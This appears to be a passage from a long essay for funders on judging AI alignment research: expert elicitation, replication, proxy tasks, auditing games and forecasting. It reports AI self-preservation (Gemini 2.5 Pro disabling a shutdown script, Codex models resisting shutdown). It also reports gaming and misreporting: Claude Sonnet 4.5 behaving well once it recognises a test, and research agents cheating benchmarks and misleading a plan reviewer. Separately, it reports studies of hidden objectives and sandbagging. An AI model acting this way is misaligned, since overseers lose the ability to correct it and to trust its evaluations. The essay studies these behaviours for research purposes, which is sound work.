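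By contrast, validating and applying interpretability methods was among the five areas on which experts agreed most, and its average ratings were high. A single question about interpretability would have missed this difference. The difference is visible because O'Brien and colleagues published the variance beside the averages, and a funder who runs a survey should do the same.

### Agreement and reputation

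People can agree that research is good because they have seen it work. Nobody needed to trust the inventors of the aeroplane once it flew. Alignment researchers cannot yet see their work tested on systems far more capable than people, so when they agree that it will help with such systems, they are agreeing on a prediction.

When a field lacks direct results, a researcher's reputation can come to depend on praise from people who already have good reputations. Suppose that everyone in a field starts with an equal say. People praise the work they find convincing, and those who receive praise gain influence, so their own praise counts for more in the next round. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way, giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages. Weighting opinions like this may be reasonable if people keep adding judgements of their own. But as more of them copy the leading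 figures, the ranking becomes more stable without becoming more accurate. A newcomer with a good theory then has to persuade the people whose theories it would replace.

People can also agree without deferring to anyone. If everyone in a room multiplies 67 by 23, they will all get 1,541, and a person who gets a different answer can ask to see the working. On an optimistic view, alignment arguments should be checked the same way, and a field that relies on reputation is failing to do its job. The pessimistic reply is that the arguments are too long, and their assumptions too uncertain, for many people to check. Both views have a point, since only some steps in an alignment argument are easy to check. An expert's agreement is worth most on the steps that the expert has personally worked through.

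Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence when they judge independently than when they copy one another. If five judges each choose the better of two proposals 62 per cent of the time, independently, they are right 92 per cent of the time when they are unanimous. If four of them copy the first, they are always unanimous but right only 62 per cent of the time. A funder who sees only a unanimous final vote can't tell whether the judges copied.

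Shared training can have much the same effect without anyone copying. The ten researchers in TASTE came from MATS and the research centre Constellation. The team told them to judge as if they were mentors on Anthropic's fellowship, and to reserve the top score for ideas at the level of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher. The team had also selected proposals partly for their resemblance to those the mentors had written. Some of the agreement in TASTE may therefore reflect how well people have learned one community's taste, and a higher agreement rate can't show whether that taste is good.

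One could test a field's judgement by listing results from several years ago that people now regard as progress and looking up what experts thought of them at the time. The test would be more convincing for results that somebody has since used than for those that have only become famous.

### When deferring makes sense

Deferring to experts is often the right choice. A funder without technical training who overrules them based on a week's reading will usually do worse than one who listens. Experts know which ideas have already been tried, including unpublished failures, and can tell when a three-month plan needs a year. Even specialists need to trust some of their colleagues' judgments to get much done, because nobody has time to work through every argument.

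Experts deserve most trust on questions where they have had feedback. Someone who has run twenty experiments on language models has seen many schedules slip and can help judge whether a new experiment is feasible. But they have had no feedback on which theory will matter for systems that don't exist yet. A funder might therefore rely on experts for much of the tractability score, but ask them to argue for their views on importance.

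Deference also gives little guidance when the experts disagree, because the funder still has to decide whom to follow. A junior researcher may sensibly defer to a senior colleague about what to work on, but should give their own opinion if a funder asks for one. If they repeat the senior colleague's opinion, the funder counts that opinion twice.

### How to ask

Several structured elicitation methods try to let experts benefit from discussion without copying each other. In the Delphi method, experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote, and revise over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers chose the method because anonymity reduces the influence of status and conformity, and written reasons show when experts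 disagree only because they misunderstood a definition. They also warn that their probabilities summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against real events.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts judge alone, talk, and then judge again privately. Baig and colleagues describe their paired discussions as similar. To support this kind of design, they cite Dalkey and Helmer's original Delphi experiment of 1963 and a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, in which a small number of group debates gave more accurate answers than a large crowd. The 2018 result is encouraging, but it concerns questions with known answers. In TASTE, which is closer to a funder's problem, discussion raised agreement only among strongly confident judgements. Nobody has yet shown that structured elicitation picks better research directions, but it makes it harder for one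 confident person to decide the outcome unnoticed, and it takes little time. At the pace of the TASTE researchers, four people could assess 30 proposals in a combined 20 hours. If every reader spent an hour on each proposal, it would take 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work.

A funder could run a round as follows:

1. Choose at least four readers for every proposal, including some who don't work on that direction and some from a rival camp. State the budget and the period in which results should appear.
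2. Have each reader write down scores and reasons alone, before hearing anyone else's opinion. Ask for importance and tractability separately, and allow ties.
3. Ask for a confidence level with each score, and which claims the reader has checked personally.
4. Put the readers in pairs to discuss their differences, and keep the pairs apart. If one partner is much more senior, exchange written reasons anonymously instead.
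5. Sort each disagreement by its cause. Correct misreadings, look up missing work, and turn different expectations into predictions that someone can check.
6. Let the readers revise their scores privately, then measure agreement between people who have not talked to each other.
7. Decide how to weigh importance against tractability, if possible before seeing the scores.
8. Keep the original and revised scores, their spread, and a sentence from each side on what it still disputes and what result would change its mind.

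## Tests that the research itself can pass or fail

Besides asking experts what they think of a piece of research, a funder can check how it performed, for example whether a second laboratory got the same result or whether a new tool solved a problem whose answer its users did not know. People still have to choose and interpret these tests, but a project can fail one even if every referee likes it.

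The table covers eight of these tests. The last three apply mainly to theory, and the times are rough.

| Test | What it tracks | When the answer comes | How someone can fake it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Whether the result is stable | Months to years | Pick a friendly group that repeats the original mistake | Whether the result matters, or means what the authors say |
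| Success on a task fixed in advance | Whether a method does a stated job | Weeks to months | Choose an easy task, or train on the test | Ideas that have no task yet |
| Beating a simple baseline | What the new method adds | Days to weeks | Tune the baseline badly | Methods that need years to mature |
| Blind test with a planted answer | Whether investigators can find something they don't know about | Weeks to months | Leave clues, or plant something easy | Problems that nobody thought to plant |
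| Costly adoption by outsiders | Whether other people find the work worth their money or time | A year or more | Subsidise the users, or count brief trials | Work that helps the public but no particular buyer |
| Proof | Whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions | As soon as someone has checked it | Hide the difficulty in the assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold for real systems |
| New prediction | Whether a theory is right about something nobody knew | Months to decades | Predict vaguely, or report only the hits | Theories too young to predict anything |
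| Confusion resolved | Whether people can now answer a question that used to defeat them | Often years | Give the old problem a new name | Whether the answer is any use |

### Checks that catch bad work without finding good work

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) distinguishes two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering establishes that a paper is what it is presented as, meaning that its code reproduces the reported numbers, its references exist and nobody copied the text. Epistemic filtering uses signals such as replication on new data, or preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data), to decide which papers are scientifically valuable. Hullman supports integrity filtering but argues that nobody has justified epistemic filtering, although many developers of AI review tools treat it as settled.

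Some invented numbers show how a check can be good at rejecting and poor at selecting. Suppose that 30 per cent of a field's papers are valuable. When someone reruns the code, 95 per cent of the valuable papers reproduce, and so do 70 per cent of the others. Then

chance that a paper is valuable if it passes = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 37 per cent

chance that a paper is valuable if it fails = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 7 per cent

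Failing the test is a good reason to put a paper aside, but passing raises the estimate only from 30 to 37 per cent, because most papers pass.

Replication on new data is more demanding, but Hullman argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a true result. If some test questions have leaked into a model's training data, or the authors compared their method with a badly tuned alternative, everyone who repeats the experiment with the same flaw will get the same wrong answer. A real improvement can also fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to show it reliably, and a broad claim may fail even though a narrower one is true.

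The value of a check also depends on the question it is used to answer. Hullman used data from psychology to model two signals, an exact replication and statistical significance. Both helped to judge how large an effect was compared with the noise, but neither improved on what one would have assumed without them about whether the effect's direction was right.

Her other objection is that if reviewers reward preregistration, researchers will do more work that is easy to plan in advance and less of the exploring and measuring that much of machine learning depends on. Accepting only results that hold under every reasonable analysis might have discouraged early work on language models, whose gains were uneven.

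In this position paper, Hullman doesn't measure how much harm such filters have done, but a funder can act on it cheaply by running the integrity checks first and using them only to reject. It also makes sense for a funder paying for a replication to ask the second group to change whatever is most likely to be wrong, such as the dataset or the tuning of the rival method, because one replication of that kind can be more useful than ten exact ones.

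### A task, and the simplest method that might solve it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on one of the field's tools, the sparse autoencoder. It breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature matches a concept people can understand. The team measured progress by how accurately a given number of active features reproduced the original activity.

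*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay from Google DeepMind, explains why the team regrets that choice. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a somewhat lower error allowed anyone to do. The team learned much more by trying the tool on tasks with a clear outcome. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on sparse features would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, and this was mostly false. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had been looking for, such as signs inside a model of whether it can recall facts about a given person or place. The team concluded that the tool did not justify the field's investment and moved most of its own effort elsewhere.

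It now recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that track progress towards a larger goal. It suggests choosing one by asking whether success would make you believe you were closer to that goal. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen benchmark while missing all the important lies.

The essay also recommends that researchers try the simplest method first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, the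 model complied every time. An elaborate study of the model's internals could hardly have improved on this result. However, the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer instruction, so the explanation did not cover every model.

The team's advice allows researchers to explore freely and then pick a proxy task that fits what they have found. This is a sensible way to work, but it is too lenient for a funder, because a task chosen after the result is known is much easier to pass. A funder can ask for a second task, chosen by someone who has not seen the data.

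### Looking for a planted answer

In Anthropic's 2025 blind auditing game, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever the automated graders used in training would score highly. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or training data.

With four teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. All four examined the same model, so adding teams would have made the estimate more precise for that model's objective but would not have measured success on other objectives. Google DeepMind calls the study great work but notes that the teams' data included a small share of plainly suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a clever text search, and that a real hidden goal might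 leave no such documents.

Auditors did much worse in a later game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They had to say which of five models were hiding some of their ability, and they classified one correctly at first and two after receiving further access. Coin tosses would average two and a half. However, the game had only one team of auditors and five models, so it can't establish a general success rate either.

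The later game is better designed in one respect, because some of its models had nothing wrong with them. If every model in a test has a planted fault, an auditor who always raises the alarm gets a perfect score. Taylor and colleagues also give little weight to methods that seemed to work once the auditors knew the answers. A funder should read reports of auditing tools the same way and ask how many of the successes came before the auditors learned what was planted.

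The auditors had only 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, or about six weeks of one person's work in total.

### Safety scores that only measure capability

A research group may report that its models score better on a safety benchmark every year. This is weak evidence of progress in safety if every developer's models do the same as they become more capable. Ren and colleagues (2024) call the practice of presenting general improvement as safety progress "safetywashing", in a paper of that name, and they offer a way to detect it:

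1. Collect the scores of many models on several standard tests of capability, such as mathematics and general knowledge.
2. Combine them into a single capability score for each model. They use the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and the safety benchmark, with higher numbers meaning safer.

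They found that many popular safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

An invented example with six models shows how the last step works. Rank 6 is the highest.

| Model | Capability | Safety benchmark A | Safety benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
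| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The rank correlation is 0.94 for benchmark A and −0.03 for benchmark B. A funder who pays for higher scores on A will probably get them even if nobody does any safety research. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a real analysis needs many more models.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be useful, since more capable models may really be safer in the respect it measures, but the improvement would have come anyway. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, because random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

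A safety score can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic later ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The subtraction itself could conceivably have caused some of the misaligned behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks it is important to rule out.

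A researcher can avoid much of the problem by comparing the same model before and after applying a safety method, and checking that its capability has not changed.

### Ten failures that have a score

Chen and colleagues did this in their August 2026 study of AI agents that look for ways to reduce ten measurable alignment failures. They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained, and in nearly all of the open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The study passes several of the tests in the table.

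Its comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt, and the agents' score is the highest of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would still be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

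They also counted cheating, which a monitor flagged in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. In ten it had imitated the format of the benchmark in its training data, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. (Some cases fall into more than one category.) Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, by resubmission. The true rate of cheating may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

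In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, which covers only the ten failures.

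The team also did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works for days, because each attempt would also take days. This matters when comparing research directions, because a group working on failures that take half an hour to test will produce far more successes than an equally good group working on failures that take days.

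### When outsiders pay to use the work

When people outside a group spend their own money or time on its work, they show that they expect something from it. Abandoning an investment is informative for the same reason. The DeepMind team moved away from sparse autoencoders after spending much of a year developing them, which is stronger evidence against the tool than a critical essay from a rival.

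Adoption shows that the work is useful to the adopter, which may have little to do with safety, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Use by AI agents is even harder to interpret, because trying a method takes an agent almost no effort. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the agents' methods against sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) built on the same approach from 2023. The team attributes this to the dominant literature, so a developer of that approach could not count these methods as hundreds of independent endorsements.

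### Proxy tasks and the streetlight objection

Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers work where progress is easier rather than on the problems that matter, and he explains this by selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. After many such decisions, most of the field works on whatever yields results, whether or not it matters. Wentworth adds that people avoid a problem when they see no way to begin, and justify avoiding it afterwards.

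Wentworth acknowledges that this mechanism would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones, so it can't show by itself that Bob is wasting his time. For that claim, he relies on other essays about why particular plans fail.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for judging interpretability research by objective tasks tied to concrete safety goals. His team reasons that researchers easily fool themselves, and that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that somebody can check. The team concedes that undirected science may produce the greatest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue with it, but expects too many researchers to choose such work because they enjoy it.

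A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replies that Newton and Darwin could not have offered a theory of change (a stated chain of steps from research to a desired outcome) before they had invented their theories. Another answers that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements, and that we can greatly reduce the risk from AI without completely solving alignment. Examples like Newton are also a biased sample, because we have forgotten most of the people who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing.

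The streetlight story, in which researchers work on easy problems instead of the hard ones that matter, assumes that somebody knows which problems those are. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* objects that theorists disagree about this. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, once published 27 points on which he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to found the field. A researcher who avoids easy problems may therefore still spend ten years on an irrelevant one.

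In the same discussion, Leo Gao compares alignment with the history of language models. For years, critics said that neural networks only imitated the surface of language and that scaling them up was no progress towards real intelligence. Gao says that this view became harder and harder to defend, and that important papers on scaling went almost unnoticed at the time. Wentworth replies that one can often see in advance that work is not leading to the hard problem. He asks whether the work will still be relevant once the rest of the problem is solved and many other things have changed. He rates interpretability fairly well by that standard, saying it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as the field seems to have.

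The two sides are therefore closer than their essays suggest, and part of their remaining disagreement could be tested. Someone could rank a dozen safety methods by their performance on proxy tasks today, publish the ranking, and repeat the comparison on each new generation of models. If the order mostly holds, proxy tasks measure something that lasts, which would favour Nanda. If it changes every time, or researchers keep having to start again, the tasks reward temporary fixes, as Wentworth would expect. A theoretical result would also favour Wentworth if later methods needed it and nobody working on proxy tasks had been close to finding it.

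The evidence so far is thin. Chen and colleagues' methods worked on somewhat larger models, which supports Nanda's view a little, but those models were of much the same kind. The evidence from Sonnet 4.5 supports both sides. A test stopped working when models became more capable, as Wentworth would predict, but researchers partly repaired it with a simple method they could try on a real model.

Wentworth offers only anecdotes for his selection mechanism. He also blames recruitment from university clubs, but a commenter speaking for MATS replies that only about a fifth of its recent scholars were undergraduates. The mechanism is still plausible, and a funder can weaken it without deciding who is right. Another commenter suggests publishing failures. If a funder pays Alice to write up why she got nowhere, she has something to show for her months of work, and the next person doesn't have to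 repeat it.

### Judging a theory while it is young

A proof is the quickest way for a theorist to check a result, but it shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. One critic in the discussion of Wentworth's essay complains that theoretical alignment work sometimes assumes an AI with unlimited computing power, or a strict boundary between the AI and the world. Another commenter replies that every technical subject studies such idealised cases. Both are right, and the useful test is whether the conclusion still holds when the assumption is relaxed.

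In his own research, for example, Wentworth studies the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts because of how the world is structured. One commenter thinks the mathematics could well turn out to be correct, but considers it extremely unlikely that a given AI model will rely on those concepts enough for people to steer it by them. A funder would need evidence on both points, and a proof would show only that the mathematics is correct.

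The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a whole line of theory by its record. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by extra assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. Followers of Newton, for instance, predicted the return of Halley's comet decades in advance. A programme is degenerating if its members adjust it only to explain facts that are already known.

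To apply this, a funder can list the main changes a group has made to its theory in the past few years, then ask what each change predicted that nobody knew at the time and whether anyone has checked. The DeepMind team's account of sparse autoencoders describes a mixed record. The prediction about unfamiliar data failed. Saying afterwards that the tool was meant for discovery would have been a degenerating move if nothing had come of it, but researchers did then discover things with it.

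The known weakness of this criterion is that its verdict comes late. Hullman notes that Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than its rival but at first less accurate, and proved better only after much further work. An early evaluator would have marked it down. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and set no deadline for giving up on one. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline no one ever has to stop, but that a deadline would sometimes make researchers abandon a good theory.

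Lakatos argued that scientists may reasonably stay with a failing programme as long as they are honest about its record. A funder can therefore ask at every renewal for a list of the theory's predictions since the last grant, including those that failed.

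## Forecasting results before the work is done

If a funder asks a theory group which of its past predictions came true, the group can choose which ones to mention. The funder can limit this selection by collecting predictions from the group and from outsiders before the work starts, then scoring them all when the results arrive.

### From an opinion to a score

To be scored, a forecast needs a question with a definite answer, a date, a resolution rule and a scoring rule. The resolution rule states what evidence will settle the question, who will check it, and what happens if the evidence never appears. The scoring rule turns each forecast into a number once the answer is known. Nobody can score "Interpretability will make real progress by 2028", because two people could look at the same results in 2028 and disagree about whether it had come true.

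A common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a lower score is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who can't beat 0.25 has added nothing. Suppose two people forecast the same four results:

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
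|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 3 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.21 | | 0.16 |

Ana and Ben both favored the correct answer on three of the four questions. Ben scores better because Ana was very sure of the answer she got wrong.

The Brier score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability he believes. If Ben believes that something has a 70 per cent chance and says so, his expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If he says 90 per cent to sound decisive, it rises to 0.25, the same as if he had said 50 per cent.

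Four questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. Someone who always says 70 or 30 per cent, and whose probabilities are exactly right, has an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. It takes about 84 questions for that difference to be twice its standard error. A small field may not produce 84 scorable results in a year, so a funder would have to pool questions across directions or wait.

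### Bets on whether a finding will hold up

Most of the evidence that people can forecast research results comes from replication studies. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.70 means roughly that the traders give the finding a 70 per cent chance of replicating. Robin Hanson first suggested markets on scientific studies in the paper "Could gambling save science?", as *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* recounts.

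*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects. In the earliest, published in 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues ran markets on psychology experiments. Colin Camerer and colleagues did the same in 2018 for social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Traders in all four projects first answered a survey about the same findings, so the markets can be compared with a much simpler method. A forecast counts as right if it was on the correct side of 50 per cent.

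| Findings | Number | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science (Camerer) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The markets got seven more findings right than the surveys, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But market prices were closer to the outcomes on average, and that difference was statistically significant. In economics, neither method did better than predicting that every finding would replicate.

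Forecasters were too optimistic. The average market price implied that 63 per cent of the findings would replicate, but only 49 per cent did. Their predictions of failure were more reliable. Of the 31 findings that the markets expected to fail, only three replicated. This difference may be partly due to replications that were too small to detect a real effect. Still, a funder who runs such a forecast should probably give more weight to a low forecast than to a high one.

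In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, a newer test, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found weaker correlations between forecasts and outcomes than in the pooled data: 0.43 rather than 0.58 for market prices, and 0.26 rather than 0.56 for survey answers. Both new estimates are very uncertain because they come from only 28 studies. The researchers regard forecasts as a complement to replication, since a forecast provides much less evidence about a finding than repeating the experiment does.

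Much of what the traders knew may have been visible in the original statistics. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. In Gordon and colleagues' data, about 74 per cent of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. These figures imply that predicting replication only for the first group would have been right about 73 per cent of the time, the same as the markets. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) uses a more careful method, which combines the p-value with an estimate of how large true effects usually are in the field. Its forecasts had a lower average squared error than the markets' forecasts.

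A funder should therefore try the cheap formula before paying for a prediction market. Funders often won't be able to use the formula in alignment, because many arguments there have no p-value and there are few replications to show how large true effects tend to be.

### What SCORE found

SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, is the largest test of such forecasts. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that it involved 865 researchers and drew on claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Researchers tried to replicate 164 of the papers and succeeded with 49 per cent.

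*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports two teams' forecasts of whether findings from 3,000 papers would replicate. Replication Markets ran surveys and markets with rewards for accuracy. repliCATS had groups discuss each claim in a structured way, then combined their estimates mathematically. On 37 papers with independent replications, the markets were right 73 per cent of the time and the groups 68 per cent. (The Center for Open Science gives 78 per cent for the markets and 76 for the groups, using the best-performing measure for each method.) Given one paper that replicated and one that did not, each method gave the first a higher chance of replicating about 76 per cent of the time. With 37 papers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the markets' 73 per cent runs from about 57 to 85,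 so the comparison can't show which method is better.

Both methods take much more work than a questionnaire, and their advantage over it looks small. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, survey answers about 41 studies correlated with market prices at 0.90. Forecasters may not need to be senior specialists. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) compared beginners with more experienced participants on claims about COVID-19 and found no significant difference in accuracy. This is encouraging for a small field with few independent experts, although a beginner can probably follow a psychology experiment more easily than an argument about neural networks.

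In SCORE, three automated systems did worse than people, and none forecast replication consistently. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition. No team beat a Brier score of 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. In the third, the center's staff scored the forecasts on 41 claims about health behaviour, and 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. These counts slightly overstate the teams' success, because each team is represented by the model that turned out best.

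The third round shows a risk in moving forecasters between fields. The models' ratings still separated stronger claims from weaker ones, as 61 per cent of the claims rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29 per cent in the bottom fifth. But their highest probabilities were much too high. The organisers suggest that the teams had anchored on earlier rounds, in which more than half of the claims replicated, compared with only 46 per cent in the third. A forecaster who is new to a field needs to know its usual success rate, and a small field may have no such figure.

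### Which of two ideas will work better?

Replication forecasters could read a finished paper, but a funder usually has to judge work that nobody has done. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether AI models can help. They gave a model two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks, and checked its answer against results from published conference papers. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search the earlier literature. It was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included an idea published after the model's training data ended. Models without this training did no better than guessing.

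Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 specialists in language technology and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the trained model on 29. A difference of seven pairs is too small to establish that the model is better, but the experts did no better than chance. The average expert agreed with the majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per cent expected if all five had tossed coins. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement, so more time might have helped.

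A paper usually appears because its method beat the alternatives, so the model could have learned to recognise the method that a paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut. The model's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not make the model favour it. They accept that they can't rule out every shortcut. In their best test, the model was right on 21 of 33 pairs built from unpublished projects. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time.

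In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on comparisons from public leaderboards, leaving out pairs with nearly equal results. It scored 77.1 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. Their main test is less like forecasting than Wen and colleagues' test, because its ideas come from the same years as the training examples. But the model also handled separate tests with newer papers and other fields.

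These models predict benchmark results, so they are useful for deciding which of two training methods to try first, but their predictions don't show whether the benchmark measures anything important.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two papers had more potential impact, defined as expected citations. They used 720,341 pairs of papers, each matched by field and date. Their best model picked the more cited paper 82.7 per cent of the time from titles and abstracts alone, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6 per cent. It did about as well on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended.

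A model trained on citations learns to favor whatever gets cited, including fashionable topics and exciting results that don't hold up. The test on 2025 papers has this problem because the papers had been out for little more than a year, and early citation counts are the most biased against unusual ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations miss delayed impact and that matching papers by field, author and topic can't remove every bias. They also used a version of this judge to train another model to propose research ideas. Other language models rated the new ideas above those from the untrained version, but nobody carried out any of them.

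### Ideas that looked better than they worked

In an earlier study, reviewers preferred research ideas generated by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ideas written by experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 ideas from both groups to researchers, who each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the results from 1 to 10.

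| | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 19 human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 24 AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 19 human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 24 AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Their final scores were also lower, but with 43 projects that difference could be chance. Stricter reviewing in the second round can't explain the larger drop, because it would have lowered both groups' scores. Newer AI systems may propose better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

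The most important result for funders is that the scores an idea received before and after the work were in most cases only weakly correlated, for people's ideas as well as AI ideas. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Researchers who compare proposals, as in TASTE, are also scoring ideas before the work is done. A funder who keeps those scores can check how well they predict later ones, and will probably want to give less weight to polished proposals that an AI system helped to write.

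### Three questions about alignment research

Si and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the finished projects were, so they asked new reviewers to judge them. This problem is worse for anyone forecasting the value of a whole research direction. The forecast can only be checked against something observable, such as a test result or a later panel's opinion, which is also a proxy for that value. The three invented questions below show how much this matters.

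| Question | How it resolves |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, will auditors who can read a model's internal activity correctly classify at least 16 of 20 models as sound or faulty? | An outside team plants the faults and keeps a sealed list |
| In October 2029, will at least four of seven panellists say that this theory has changed how they would test a model before release? | A vote, with written reasons |
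| Will this theory have made a catastrophe from highly capable AI less likely? | Nobody can resolve it |

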